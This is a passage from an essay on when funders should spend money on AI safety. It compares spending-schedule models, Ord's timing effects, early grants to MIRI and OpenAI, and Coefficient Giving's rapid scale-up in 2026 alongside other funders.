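They also compared their schedules with spending only the interest, which keeps the fund the same size, and found that their schedules did 5% to 15% better. Spending only the interest was already far faster than what funders were doing. Cook assumed that the community's capital would grow by 20% a year at first, slowing toward 8.5%, so a funder who spent only the interest would have spent 20% of the fund in the first year. In the model, most of the possible improvement came from raising spending to roughly that rate, and the exact schedule mattered less.

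The headline range also assumes that the funder knows all 40 inputs. In November 2022, Cook ran the model again with random values for nearly all of them. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before 2030 and 6% after. These runs used few samples, but a funder unsure of the inputs should give them more weight than the 35% figure. They still favoured spending faster than the 3% estimate, but by a much smaller margin than the headline range did.

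One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the model had to be wrong somewhere, because lowering standards enough to spend so much faster would clearly be a terrible idea. The commenter suggested that wasteful grants might damage the movement's reputation, or that funders had already funded every worthwhile project. The model assumes that more money always buys something useful, though with diminishing returns. Cook and Corlouer accepted that funders in 2022 lacked good projects and the staff to vet them, but noted that early grants can create projects for later money to support.

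### Why the two models disagree

If the median forecast for AGI is 2050, Dickens's fund spends at most 3% a year, while Cook and Corlouer's spends 5% to 15%. If AGI is about a decade away, Dickens's fund spends 5% and Cook and Corlouer's spends 25% to 35%. The models' different treatment of leftover money explains much of the gap, as Dickens's earlier draft suggests. Another cause is that Dickens's fund can turn any amount of money into research instantly at a constant price, so it loses nothing by saving for decades and then buying a great deal at once. Cook and Corlouer's funder gets much less for its money when it rushes.

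A stripped-down version of their model makes the remaining causes easier to see. Suppose the funder buys only research, AGI has the same chance h of arriving every year, and each unit of research raises the chance of success equally. The best share of capital to spend each year is then

(h + d − a × r) / (1 − a)

A 2040 median, seen from 2022, implies an h of about 3.9%. With Cook's guesses for a and d and a return of 8.5%, the funder should then spend about 5% a year. The spending rate is 12% for a 2030 median and 3% for a 2050 median. Research decay does not appear in the formula because, when h is constant, it lowers the value of early and late spending in the same proportion.

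These rates are well below the full model's 12%, 30% and 10% for medium difficulty. Influence accounts for some of the difference. Cook guesses that the influence a dollar could buy shrank by about 8% a year between 2017 and 2022, which has the same effect on timing as adding 8 points to h. With a 2040 median, a fund that bought only influence should have spent about 15% a year. So donors who think access to AI companies and lawmakers is getting more expensive have a reason to give sooner, even if their timelines are long.

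The S-shaped curve can also reverse the formula's implication that a higher return favours saving. Cook and Corlouer found that in the full model, a funder should spend more slowly if the fund grows more slowly, though still faster than it grows. A funder who starts with more money should also spend faster. They attributed the effect of fund size to the curve, because a rich funder can head straight for its steep middle, while a poor one has to save up to reach it. Growth probably works the same way, since it also makes the funder richer.

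If a is close to 1, returns barely diminish, and the formula becomes the all-or-nothing rule for small donors, which is to give everything now if h + d is greater than r and otherwise wait. A small donor should use their own expected return for r instead of Cook's 20%, because much of that 20% came from new donors joining, and keeping $10,000 invested does not attract more of them. The model has the same problem for the whole community, because it treats all growth as interest on unspent money. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a separate stream of new money and doubted that it would change the recommendations much.

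### The fire alarm

The model has an optional "fire alarm", a moment when funders learn exactly how soon AGI will arrive and can spend on last-minute work. Cook and Corlouer left it off in their main results. They wrote that a funder would then want to spend everything left, but their equations let the funder spend only part of the money, by default 10% over six months. Funders might doubt the alarm, fail to sell their assets in time or be unable to make grants fast enough.

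Cook expected this money to buy little research. Panic could waste effort, and the most useful technical work might happen inside laboratories closed to outsiders. But people would know what AGI looked like, and more of them would take the danger seriously. Cook lowered a, the exponent for returns, from 0.3 to 0.05 for research and from 0.2 to 0.1 for influence.

Even so, a six-month alarm raised the probability of success by 36%, and a one-year alarm in which funders could spend 20% of their money raised it by 56%. An alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it, which surprised Cook and Corlouer. They guessed that an alarm works like having more money.

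Trammell, whose game between patient and impatient funders had favoured waiting, found an error in this part of the model. Its comparison of spending before and after the alarm seemed to depend on the unit of money. Suppose funders spend $400 million a year on research. Counted in millions, 400^0.3 is 6.0 before the alarm and 400^0.05 is 1.35 after it, so the same money buys less than a quarter as much after the alarm, ignoring existing research. Counted in billions, 0.4^0.3 is 0.76 and 0.4^0.05 is 0.96, so the money buys more after the alarm, because a lower exponent reduces the result only when the number is above 1.

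Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after an alarm, and that the model counted money in millions, which avoided the reversal. These points answer the objection for the table of spending rates, but the size of the 36% and 56% gains still depends on the unit. Cook proposed using the same exponent before and after the alarm, with a multiplier to make late spending more or less productive. In a later comment, Cook called the existing method "subtly problematic" but had not calculated the corrected results.

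It is uncertain even whether the alarm should speed up or slow down earlier spending. The runs with random inputs allowed spending after an alarm, and Cook thought they would probably have recommended a faster pace without that option, the opposite of the earlier finding. In the forum discussion, Cook said that the main results probably overstate the best spending rate if there will be many good opportunities after an alarm. The model gives little guidance to donors who want to keep money for the final months before AGI.

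### One planner or several funders

Trammell's broader criticism applies to both models. Finding the best spending schedule is an optimisation problem if one person can allocate the whole AI safety budget and AI companies behave the same way whatever that person does. Trammell thought the model was largely on the right track under those assumptions. But a funder who controls only part of the budget is playing a game, because other funders may change their plans in response, and games become very hard to solve as one adds realistic details. Trammell said this difference partly explained why the two approaches reached different conclusions, but allowed that a single planner might be the better approximation for AI safety.

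Cook called this a fair point. The project had begun with preventing AI-caused suffering on a vast scale, a narrower field with roughly one large funder. But Cook thought the assumption also worked well enough for AI risk in general, because its funders share a goal and their work does not change the companies' behaviour much.

A shared goal makes funders more likely to coordinate, but individual donors still need to know what the others are doing. If everyone followed the best schedule, the last dollar spent each year would do the same amount of good, so a small donor could give at any time. If the others spend too slowly, a dollar given now does more good than one given later.

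Trammell also judged that the model's mistakes made its numbers unreliable, and encouraged others to start from it and check the details carefully. Using the model, Cook and Corlouer found that funders should spend faster if research depends on a few key steps that few people can take, or if many people can work in parallel, than in the case in between. They could not explain the first result.

They thought the model's biggest weakness was that it ignores safety research that other people pay for, such as work at universities. If outsiders do most of the research, the funder's schedule hardly matters. They considered this a bigger problem for people with long timelines, since outsiders would have more time to contribute.

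### A peak after the most likely date

Cook and Corlouer's article includes a second model, in which the funder builds up capacity (money, skills, connections and trust) and can use it up by "crunching", which means doing work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first, slowing to 20%, while the results of crunching decay by about 39% a year. With a median AI timeline of 2030, the funder should crunch 5% to 10% of its capacity each year. With a median of 2040 or 2050, it should crunch no more than about 3% a year for a long time.

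In every case, crunching peaks after the most likely date of AGI. A commenter found this so counterintuitive that they thought it might count against the whole model. Cook and Corlouer had explained that the peak comes late because capacity grows. Just after the most likely date, the probability of AGI falls slowly, perhaps by 5% a year, so capacity that grows by 20% a year is still worth keeping. Crunching peaks only when the probability falls about as fast as capacity grows.

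The logic is sound, and a log-normal distribution leaves plenty of probability after its peak. But the plan depends on capacity growing quickly for many years. With ordinary investments that return 8%, spending would peak earlier. The funder would also still hold much of its capacity if AGI arrived on the most likely date.

When a commenter, Alex HT, asked about people instead of money, Dickens got a result that favoured waiting even longer. Dickens assumed that the field had 1% of the workers it would need, that recruitment and training added 20% a year, and that the median date was 2050. In the resulting plan, everyone worked on building capacity until 2050, and about 30% of each decade's labour went into research after that. This plan would produce no safety research if AGI arrived in 2040. Dickens was not sure the model handled labour correctly, since researchers can keep working after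 a decade.

### The inputs in late 2026

The Metaculus median for AGI has moved from 2040 to November 2030 since Cook used it. That is about four years away, compared with about eight in Cook and Corlouer's shortest case. Their distribution also puts very little probability on the first few years, which no longer fits the views of forecasters who take AGI in 2027 seriously. They acknowledged that more weight on those years would raise the initial spending rate. Dickens's model has a worse problem, because it treats 2026 to 2036 as a single spending decision. Funders could still use it to choose what share to spend over the decade, but not whether to spend it in 2027 or in 2035.

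Cook's model started with $4 billion for AI safety, about 15% of a total that was more than half Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. That figure was out of date within three weeks, because Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. In the model, halving the money lowered the probability of success from 32% to 22%, while a tenfold increase raised it to 67%. Anyone running the model now would have to guess how much AI company shareholders will give, and that guess could easily matter more than all the other inputs combined.

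Most of the 40 inputs have no updated values. The simplified formula needs only a few, and the table below uses current forecasts and Cook's 2022 guesses for the rest. The last column assumes that influence keeps getting more expensive at the 2017–2022 rate.

| Forecast | Yearly chance of arrival | Best yearly spending, research only | Best yearly spending, influence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | 2% | 2% | 13% |
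| Metaculus, general AI | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Lifland and colleagues, low end | 35% | 49% | 54% |

Someone who accepts the expert panel's dates and thinks other funders spend 3% a year has a reason to save money meant for research but give to policy work now. Under either of the other two forecasts, spending 3% a year is far too slow for both research and policy work.

Some of the model's other assumptions have aged in ways that are harder to quantify. Cook and Corlouer assumed that better AI would not make safety research cheaper, though they mentioned AI assistants as a possibility. Such assistants are now in ordinary use, which is a reason to keep some research money for later. The model also assumes that funders cannot delay AGI. For a donor who thinks new laws might slow development, early spending on influence is worth more than the model implies. Finally, the alarm in the model is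 never wrong. METR's report in the autumn of 2026 sharply changed some forecasts but still left experts' forecasts decades apart.

Donors do not need to settle all of this before acting. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) used the model to estimate how much funders lose by planning around the wrong timelines. Funders who went from near certainty of a 2039 median to near certainty of a 2027 one could raise their estimated probability of success by 40% by changing their schedule. Those who changed their minds in the other direction could raise it by 20%, although when safety was hard, the funders who gained most were those who had been wrongly confident in short timelines. Small changes of mind mattered very little. For a funder whose credence in short timelines rose from 40% to 60%, the old schedule was still almost as good as the new one.

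## Early AI safety grants and whether later money buys less or more

Cook had to guess how much a dollar would buy in different years. Funders have made AI safety grants for more than a decade, and the results of those grants are some evidence of whether opportunities are improving or getting worse. The change in how much a dollar buys is the third number in the one-year rule.

### Ord's five effects

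The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, wrote an early and influential analysis of the question, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). It describes five effects that make work more or less valuable depending on when people do it. The article is about labour, but the effects also apply to money because donations to AI safety mainly pay for people.

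Nearsightedness is the only one of these considerations that favours waiting. People see distant dangers less clearly than near ones. Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another part of AI was more dangerous, that ordinary AI research would have produced her results anyway, or that policy work mattered more. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by starting later.

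Course setting means noticing that a movement is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it. For example, a movement that is training specialists in one danger when it needs people with general skills gains more by noticing this in its second year than in its twentieth.

Self-improvement is a lasting gain in ability that takes little upkeep. Someone who earns a degree at 22 can use it for longer than someone who earns it at 50. Ord also counts political influence as self-improvement, along with anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse.

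Growth is early work that increases the amount of later work. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thought recruiting could do far better, with an hour spent on it early producing perhaps a hundred hours of later work, but he warned that growing too fast might make a movement lose its values or fall apart.

Serial depth matters when each step can't start until the one before it is finished. Builders cannot put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first, however many workers they hire. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the business examples involved delays of at most a couple of years.

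Experts surveyed at the time gave a median date of 2040 for human-level AI. Ord thought that with that much time left, research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as research done later, while recruiting or course setting might be worth ten times as much. A tenfold rise over 26 years is about 9% a year. So a donor to research would have gained by waiting, even with no investment return, if the yearly chance of money ceasing to matter was below about 8%.

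Ord made exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is real, earns academic respect or gives a movement something concrete to gather around. A commenter put the last point more strongly, arguing that a movement attracts researchers by doing interesting research, and that if it only talks about doing research it will attract people who like to talk.

### The case for preparing for early AI

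Ord's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that uncertainty about when AI would arrive justified more direct research. If AI arrives early, few people will have worked on the problem by then, so each extra piece of work counts for more. Only people working now can prepare for that case, whereas people living later can still prepare for AI that arrives late.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (early) with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away (late):

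value of early-AI work ÷ value of late-AI work = (P_early ÷ P_late) × (n_early ÷ n_late) × (W_late ÷ W_early)

P is the probability of each case. The n terms measure how relevant today's work would be, allowing for nearsightedness. W is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. Because nobody knows how hard the problem is, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same chance of success, so one more unit of work adds less when W is larger.

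Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated three terms whose product gives the value of work aimed at early AI relative to work aimed at late AI. Their median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work aimed at early AI therefore came out about three times as valuable, even though they thought late AI was more than four times as likely. A second version assumed that work done now attracts more work later. It replaced the last two terms with a single ratio, with a median of 3, comparing how much work people had already done on each problem. This gave 0.66, making work aimed at late AI about 1.5 times as valuable. The individual estimates varied so much that using one person's numbers instead of another's could reverse the conclusion.

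The current Metaculus median falls within the early period, which runs to 2035. If the researchers had thought early and late AI equally likely, the two versions would have given 15 and 3, both favouring preparation for early AI. If Metaculus is right, the experts' long timelines misled donors more than the choice of model did.

One objection to this kind of argument is that early researchers take the easy problems and leave harder ones for everyone else, so they add no more to the total than late researchers do. This doesn't affect Cotton-Barratt's argument, which depends on how little work people will have done if AI comes early, whatever order they do it in.

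### What early grants bought

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was one of the first organisations to work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016), the consensus was that MIRI's work was unlikely to help if deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

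In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) described as by far its largest contribution to date. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* says the funder remained sceptical on balance, but now saw a stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. Further grants of $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020 brought its total general support for MIRI to $14.6 million.

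In late 2020, MIRI's leaders said that the research programme they had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and MIRI later moved mainly into public communication and policy. Deep learning did produce the systems that now worry people, so the advisers' doubts look well founded and the grants are a good example of nearsightedness. But the grants also kept together a group of people who could change direction, and Ord had expected such flexible resources to hold their value better than specific research.

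US consumer prices have risen by roughly a third since 2017, so the $3.75 million grant would be about $5 million today. Researchers' pay has probably risen faster. But the mathematics should need far fewer people, because AI now solves hard open problems. A donor who had waited could probably fund similar theorems for less money, though they would have less reason to want them.

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in the hope of gaining influence there. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. According to Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

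Open Philanthropy (2017) justified its grant to OpenAI more by the partnership than by the research the grant would fund. It reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups working only on safety. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

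The prediction about OpenAI's importance was right, but it is much harder to judge whether the grant did any good. OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, and its release of ChatGPT in 2022 intensified competition between AI companies. A forum commenter who had reviewed correspondence from the time and talked to Karnofsky thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant, and that it would more likely have looked for investors sooner. The commenter also said it is hard to tell what difference a single board member makes. Another commenter replied that extra money pays for extra experiments, any of which might produce the breakthrough that attracts investors. If the grant sped up OpenAI's progress, it may have done harm.

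A similar seat can no longer be bought for anything close to $30 million. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, more than 30 times as much. Influence over AI companies has clearly become more expensive, as Cook assumed, but that doesn't prove that the early purchase was a good one.

Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) records a smaller grant of $2.4 million over four years for technical research at a university institute then led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Bengio became one of the most prominent scientists warning about AI in 2023, though how much the grant contributed to this is unknown. Less than a decade ago, a university could train a language model on a handful of GPUs, the chips used for AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Companies now build the leading models and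 do a growing share of the safety research. At $600,000 a year, the same grant would still pay for a few academics, but they could no longer build a leading model to study.

### Training people with less time left

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives a simple argument that supports Ord's advice to recruit early. A person with a little time to spare could spend it on safety research or on persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of that research. Persuading the friend would nearly double the person's lifetime contribution, provided the friend would not have joined the field anyway and the work is useful.

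Short timelines weaken this argument. A one-year training programme yields 24 years of work from each successful trainee if AI arrives in 25 years, but only three if AI arrives in four, an eighth as much for the same cost. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) similarly treats outreach to school and university students as much less valuable if AI automates its own research by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045.

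MATS, a large programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, has kept some of the best records. For every graduate working to make AI more capable, about eight work on safety. MATS also reports that applications are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people working in AI safety research grows only 1.25-fold. This suggests that jobs and experienced supervisors are scarcer than candidates, so money for new research groups may do more than money for another round of recruitment.

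The early movement's largest effects may not appear in any programme's records. People worried about AI risk helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone who counts those companies as results of early movement building, and thinks they made AI more dangerous by speeding it up, could conclude that the growth Ord recommended did more harm than good. Whether to count the companies is debatable, but a donor who takes credit for the safety researchers needs a reason to leave the companies out.

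### Gaps in the record

Few public evaluations compare early grants with later ones. Open Philanthropy planned informal yearly reviews of the OpenAI grant and a deeper one after three years to assess whether OpenAI was a positive force. Its decisions to renew other grants also provide some evidence, but mostly of how promising a group looked at the time. For example, it greatly increased MIRI's funding in 2017 after a favourable review, and MIRI's leaders gave up on their new research programme three years later.

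When Toby Tremlett revived Ord's article on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, readers could vote on whether the movement should have put more into community growth over the past decade and less into research. One commenter leaned towards growth because the field still lacks the talent and power it needs, but was reluctant to criticize what had been a marked success. This is informed opinion at best, since nobody can test what a different budget would have achieved.

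Research can succeed by the usual measures and still come at the wrong time. One AI safety researcher reviewed the papers they had worked on in 2024 and judged that half were mistimed. In one case, the findings depended heavily on models that were soon out of date, and the same study would have been cheaper and more relevant in 2026. Yet good conferences had accepted nearly all the papers or seemed likely to, and some had many citations.

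Early grants also look better than they were when people judge them only by the groups that survived. Suppose a funder gave $1 million each to ten groups in 2016. Eight closed without achieving anything, and the other two each did $4 million worth of good. Someone who looks only at the survivors will conclude that each dollar did $4 worth of good, but the average across all ten groups was 80 cents. The failures are hard to find, because a group that closes stops publishing reports and often takes down its website. MIRI, OpenAI and the Montreal institute all still exist, which is partly why people can trace their grants.

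Looking at only a handful of grants can also understate the returns. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large success, so a small sample can easily miss the one success that justified the rest. Three or four famous cases can show how grants succeed or fail, but they are not enough to estimate the average return.

### Better systems to study and cheaper labour

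The most quoted estimate in favour of later work is Paul Christiano's guess, in a 2023 forum comment, that most of the safety community's work was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe, although he thought the average gap was smaller. He argued that as the danger approaches, safety research becomes much more useful and the world invests more in adapting.

If the danger comes in 2030, a tenfold rise over seven years is about 39% a year, which easily outweighs a 15% yearly chance that money stops mattering. But Christiano was discussing whether slowing AI early is worth less than slowing it late, and the estimate compares units of work rather than dollars. A donor who saves benefits only if the money can still hire good people at the end. If a dollar bought a tenth as much work by then, the gain would disappear.

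Some of the improvement in the systems that safety researchers can study has already happened. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander explained why studying stronger systems might teach researchers more. Someone working on the safety of industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about today's AI. But the safety researchers Alexander spoke to said existing models already gave them plenty to do. One thought the case for reaching stronger systems quickly had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

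Ord was probably right that much technical research in 2014 was premature, but it doesn't follow that donors should still wait. Researchers can now experiment on systems that write software and work as agents, which are far closer to dangerous AI than anything available in 2014. Waiting another year will bring better systems to study, but the improvement will be smaller than the one since 2014, when researchers had almost nothing to study.

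AI labour is a stronger reason to delay some projects. Suppose that each year AI halves the programming time a project needs. Twelve months of programming today would take three months if the project started two years later. If there is a 15% chance each year that money stops mattering, waiting two years gives 4 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.9 times as much expected work per dollar. This holds only if programming is the whole cost and the result is just as useful two years later. For example, programming might be the whole cost of a survey of how current models misbehave, but the survey would be less useful in two years.

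Forethought expects AI workers to be much easier to add than human ones. Once an AI can do a job, a funder can run many equally skilled copies without recruiting or training anyone. This is one reason Forethought thinks money has more leverage if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if that happens by the end of 2027. If it happens by the end of 2027, a shortage of talent would limit the field more than a shortage of money, and tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well. Another $10,000 from a small donor would also add little if the best groups already have all the money they can use.

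Today's research may stay valuable even if AI labour becomes cheap. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two possibilities. Suppose human researchers will have produced 100 units of progress by crunch time. If AI then adds 1,000 units, 10 more units from humans today raise the total by less than 1%. If AI instead multiplies human progress by ten, the same 10 units raise the total by 10%. The second case is plausible where people must understand the subject to direct the AI and judge its results. A donor who expects this should fund people who are building expertise now and leave routine engineering for later.

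### What gets harder to buy

Several kinds of work become less effective if delayed, whatever happens to the price of AI labour. New organisations need time to find a director, hire staff and earn the trust of companies or officials. If the field has three years left and a group needs two of them to become effective, doubling its budget in the third year won't make up for a late start. Serial depth (the need to do some work in sequence) seemed minor to Ord because he thought 25 or more years remained, so a two-year delay would use up only a small part of the time left.

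Political work has similar delays. A candidate who wins a state office may reach an influential national office ten years later, so Forethought considers support for junior politicians more valuable on longer timelines. The same goes for building a safety community in China. Donors who expect AI around 2040 still have time to fund either, but they have to start well before then. If AI arrives by 2028, the best time has probably passed, and donors who expect this would do better to support people who already have influence.

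Rising salaries also reduce how much a later donation can buy. AI companies and nonprofits hire from the same small group of experienced researchers, so a nonprofit has to offer more each time the companies raise pay. The companies also control access to their newest models. Outside researchers can still study public models, audit the companies' claims and work on policy, but some experiments require a company's permission, which a donor can't count on being able to buy later.

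How much other donors give can matter more than all of this. After the FTX bankruptcy, *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* observed that donors had less money than before while the number of AI safety projects needing funding had grown dramatically, so the next dollar seemed to do more good than in the past. Anyone who had saved through the boom of 2021 and early 2022 could therefore buy more afterwards, even though the easy gains were further in the past and salaries were higher. That would have been luck, since few donors saw the collapse coming. A large inflow of new money would make the next dollar do less good.

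## How fast the largest AI safety funder spends

Most of the grant money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures has no staff and relies on Coefficient Giving to find and assess grants. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the couple have given away more than $5 billion across all causes and want to give away nearly all their remaining wealth during their lifetimes. How fast they give largely determines what another dollar for AI safety achieves in a given year.

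### Five percent a year

GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) set out the couple's first spending rule, a ceiling of 5% of their available capital a year. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, then ran Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures. The figure matched the legal minimum payout for US private foundations, though most of the couple's money was outside any foundation. Spending at that rate would keep the fortune roughly the same size while the staff learned how to give, and the percentage was supposed to rise later. GiveWell already described the team as more limited by time than by money.

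In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) expected the staff to finish investigating over $100 million of grants that year, up from under $20 million in 2015, but said this was still well short of the budget.

Karnofsky also asked how much good the "last dollar" would do, meaning the final dollar the couple would give away from the money they had then. Suppose there are four independent ways in which the last dollar could do five times as much good as a gift to GiveWell's top charities, each with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%, so a saved dollar does at least 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much good as that gift on average. One of the four was a large need for money in a cause such as AI risk. Karnofsky had seen few opportunities to give there, but thought billions of dollars' worth might appear if transformative AI came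 to look imminent.

The funder was also unsure which AI work would help. Its current leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it could not tell whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce the danger or push development to countries with lower safety standards. It mostly paid for academic research, new institutions and training.

By 2024 these reasons had weakened, but technical safety research still received only about $50 million. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, called this rate "too slow". The organisation had struggled to hire qualified senior staff and had failed to find an experienced outsider to run the programme. Earlier technical grants had also disappointed it, and it was slow to notice that better AI models were making the research more useful. Saving money until AI looked imminent was a defensible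 plan in 2016, but it also required having people who could spend the money at that point.

### From $168 million to over $1 billion

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, it reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

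These figures cover technical safety, security and field-building, which includes training people and starting organisations. They exclude biosecurity, which received at least another $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. The description of these figures does not mention policy, so some policy grants may be missing too. The 2025 grants listed in the two most relevant public funds total about $400 million.

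Coefficient Giving's funding for technical safety alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The letter also reports total giving of over $1 billion in 2025, but that covers all causes, including global health and farm animals, and over $200 million of it came from donors other than Good Ventures. That total is easy to confuse with the 2026 forecast for AI.

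Some commitments also cover several years of spending. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years, or roughly $23 million a year. The research group Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, or more than $35 million a year. Much of the $1 billion will therefore pay for work in 2027 and 2028, and a donor who plans to give in those years should count it as funding the field already has.

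In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could use more money in 2027 and 2028. Six months later, it expected to commit almost three times as much in 2026 as in 2025.

### Why the funder sped up

Coefficient Giving gave two reasons in September. The first was that the programme's leader had come to expect transformative AI sooner because of AI companies' revenue growth, coding agents and daily use of AI. The second was that other donors, including Anthropic's shareholders and the OpenAI Foundation, may soon give money. Coefficient Giving argued that money received now is worth more than money arriving in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

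Coefficient Giving has explained the second reason more fully for global health. Its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) argues that funders do the most good by spreading their combined spending evenly over time, so those with cash now should spend early to balance later spending by funders who cannot yet sell their assets. That later money depends on volatile assets, and Coefficient Giving thinks it is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero.

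Coefficient Giving's global health funding shows how much a large funder's plans can change in a year. In December 2025, it required each dollar to do about as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). By July 2026, it had halved that requirement (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026), so a donor who had waited since December would have found its weakest acceptable global health grant doing half as much good per dollar. On 30 November, new commitments brought the three-year total to $4.5 billion, an increase that Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributed mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's own wish to give faster.

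A similar calculation suggests that spending slowly on AI safety reduced the good the money could do. Good Ventures' available assets grew by roughly 50% from the end of 2023 to December 2025, so a dollar held back became about $1.50. But if the value of the last dollar is inversely proportional to spending, going from $168 million to $1 billion reduces it to about a sixth. Together, these figures imply that a dollar held back would do about a quarter as much good as one spent earlier, so waiting was worthwhile only if the supply of good projects roughly quadrupled in the meantime. Better models did make a lot of new research possible, but Berger's verdict on 2024 suggests that the funder would not defend the delay for that reason.

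It is harder to say whether $1 billion a year is now the right rate. Suppose the couple have $25 billion. If they intend a sixth of it for AI safety, the share that Cook and Corlouer assumed, they are spending 24% of that money a year. If they intend half, they are spending 8%. The Metaculus forecast implies that a dollar loses about 15% of its value each year, which is between the two. The test from Trammell's simplified case is whether other funders grant a larger share of their assets than the donor's δ, and the answer depends on how much the couple intend for AI safety.

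### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main limit on how much it can do. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

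In spring 2026 the organisation told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in grants in their first year, and that with one fewer hire, that money would usually be granted a year later. In the earlier example, where a dollar held for a year does 0.92 times as much good, delaying $30 million loses the equivalent of about $2.5 million, far more than a grantmaker's salary. A donor with the right experience might do more good by taking the job than by donating.

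One commenter found the shortage hard to believe. They said they could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund already hires temporary evaluators, who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars in grants. They argued that Coefficient Giving could copy this method if it works, and that if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm and should stop.

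A senior grantmaker replied that new staff would spend most of their time working out what the field lacks and recruiting founders to build it, which takes much longer per dollar than assessing applications. Good groups could still have funding gaps. Some want money from other funders, some could use more but not well enough to meet the funder's standard, some have grown since their last grant, and some are waiting in the queue. The commenter and the grantmaker may both be right, because starting a new institute requires scarce expertise, while giving another $10,000 to a well-known group in the queue requires much less.

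### What other funders give

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that donates and invests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Schmidt Sciences belongs to Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Lightcone Commons is a new platform where several funders share the cost of a grant. The figures for these funders are rough estimates based on public statements.

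| Funder | AI safety, 2025 | AI safety, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |

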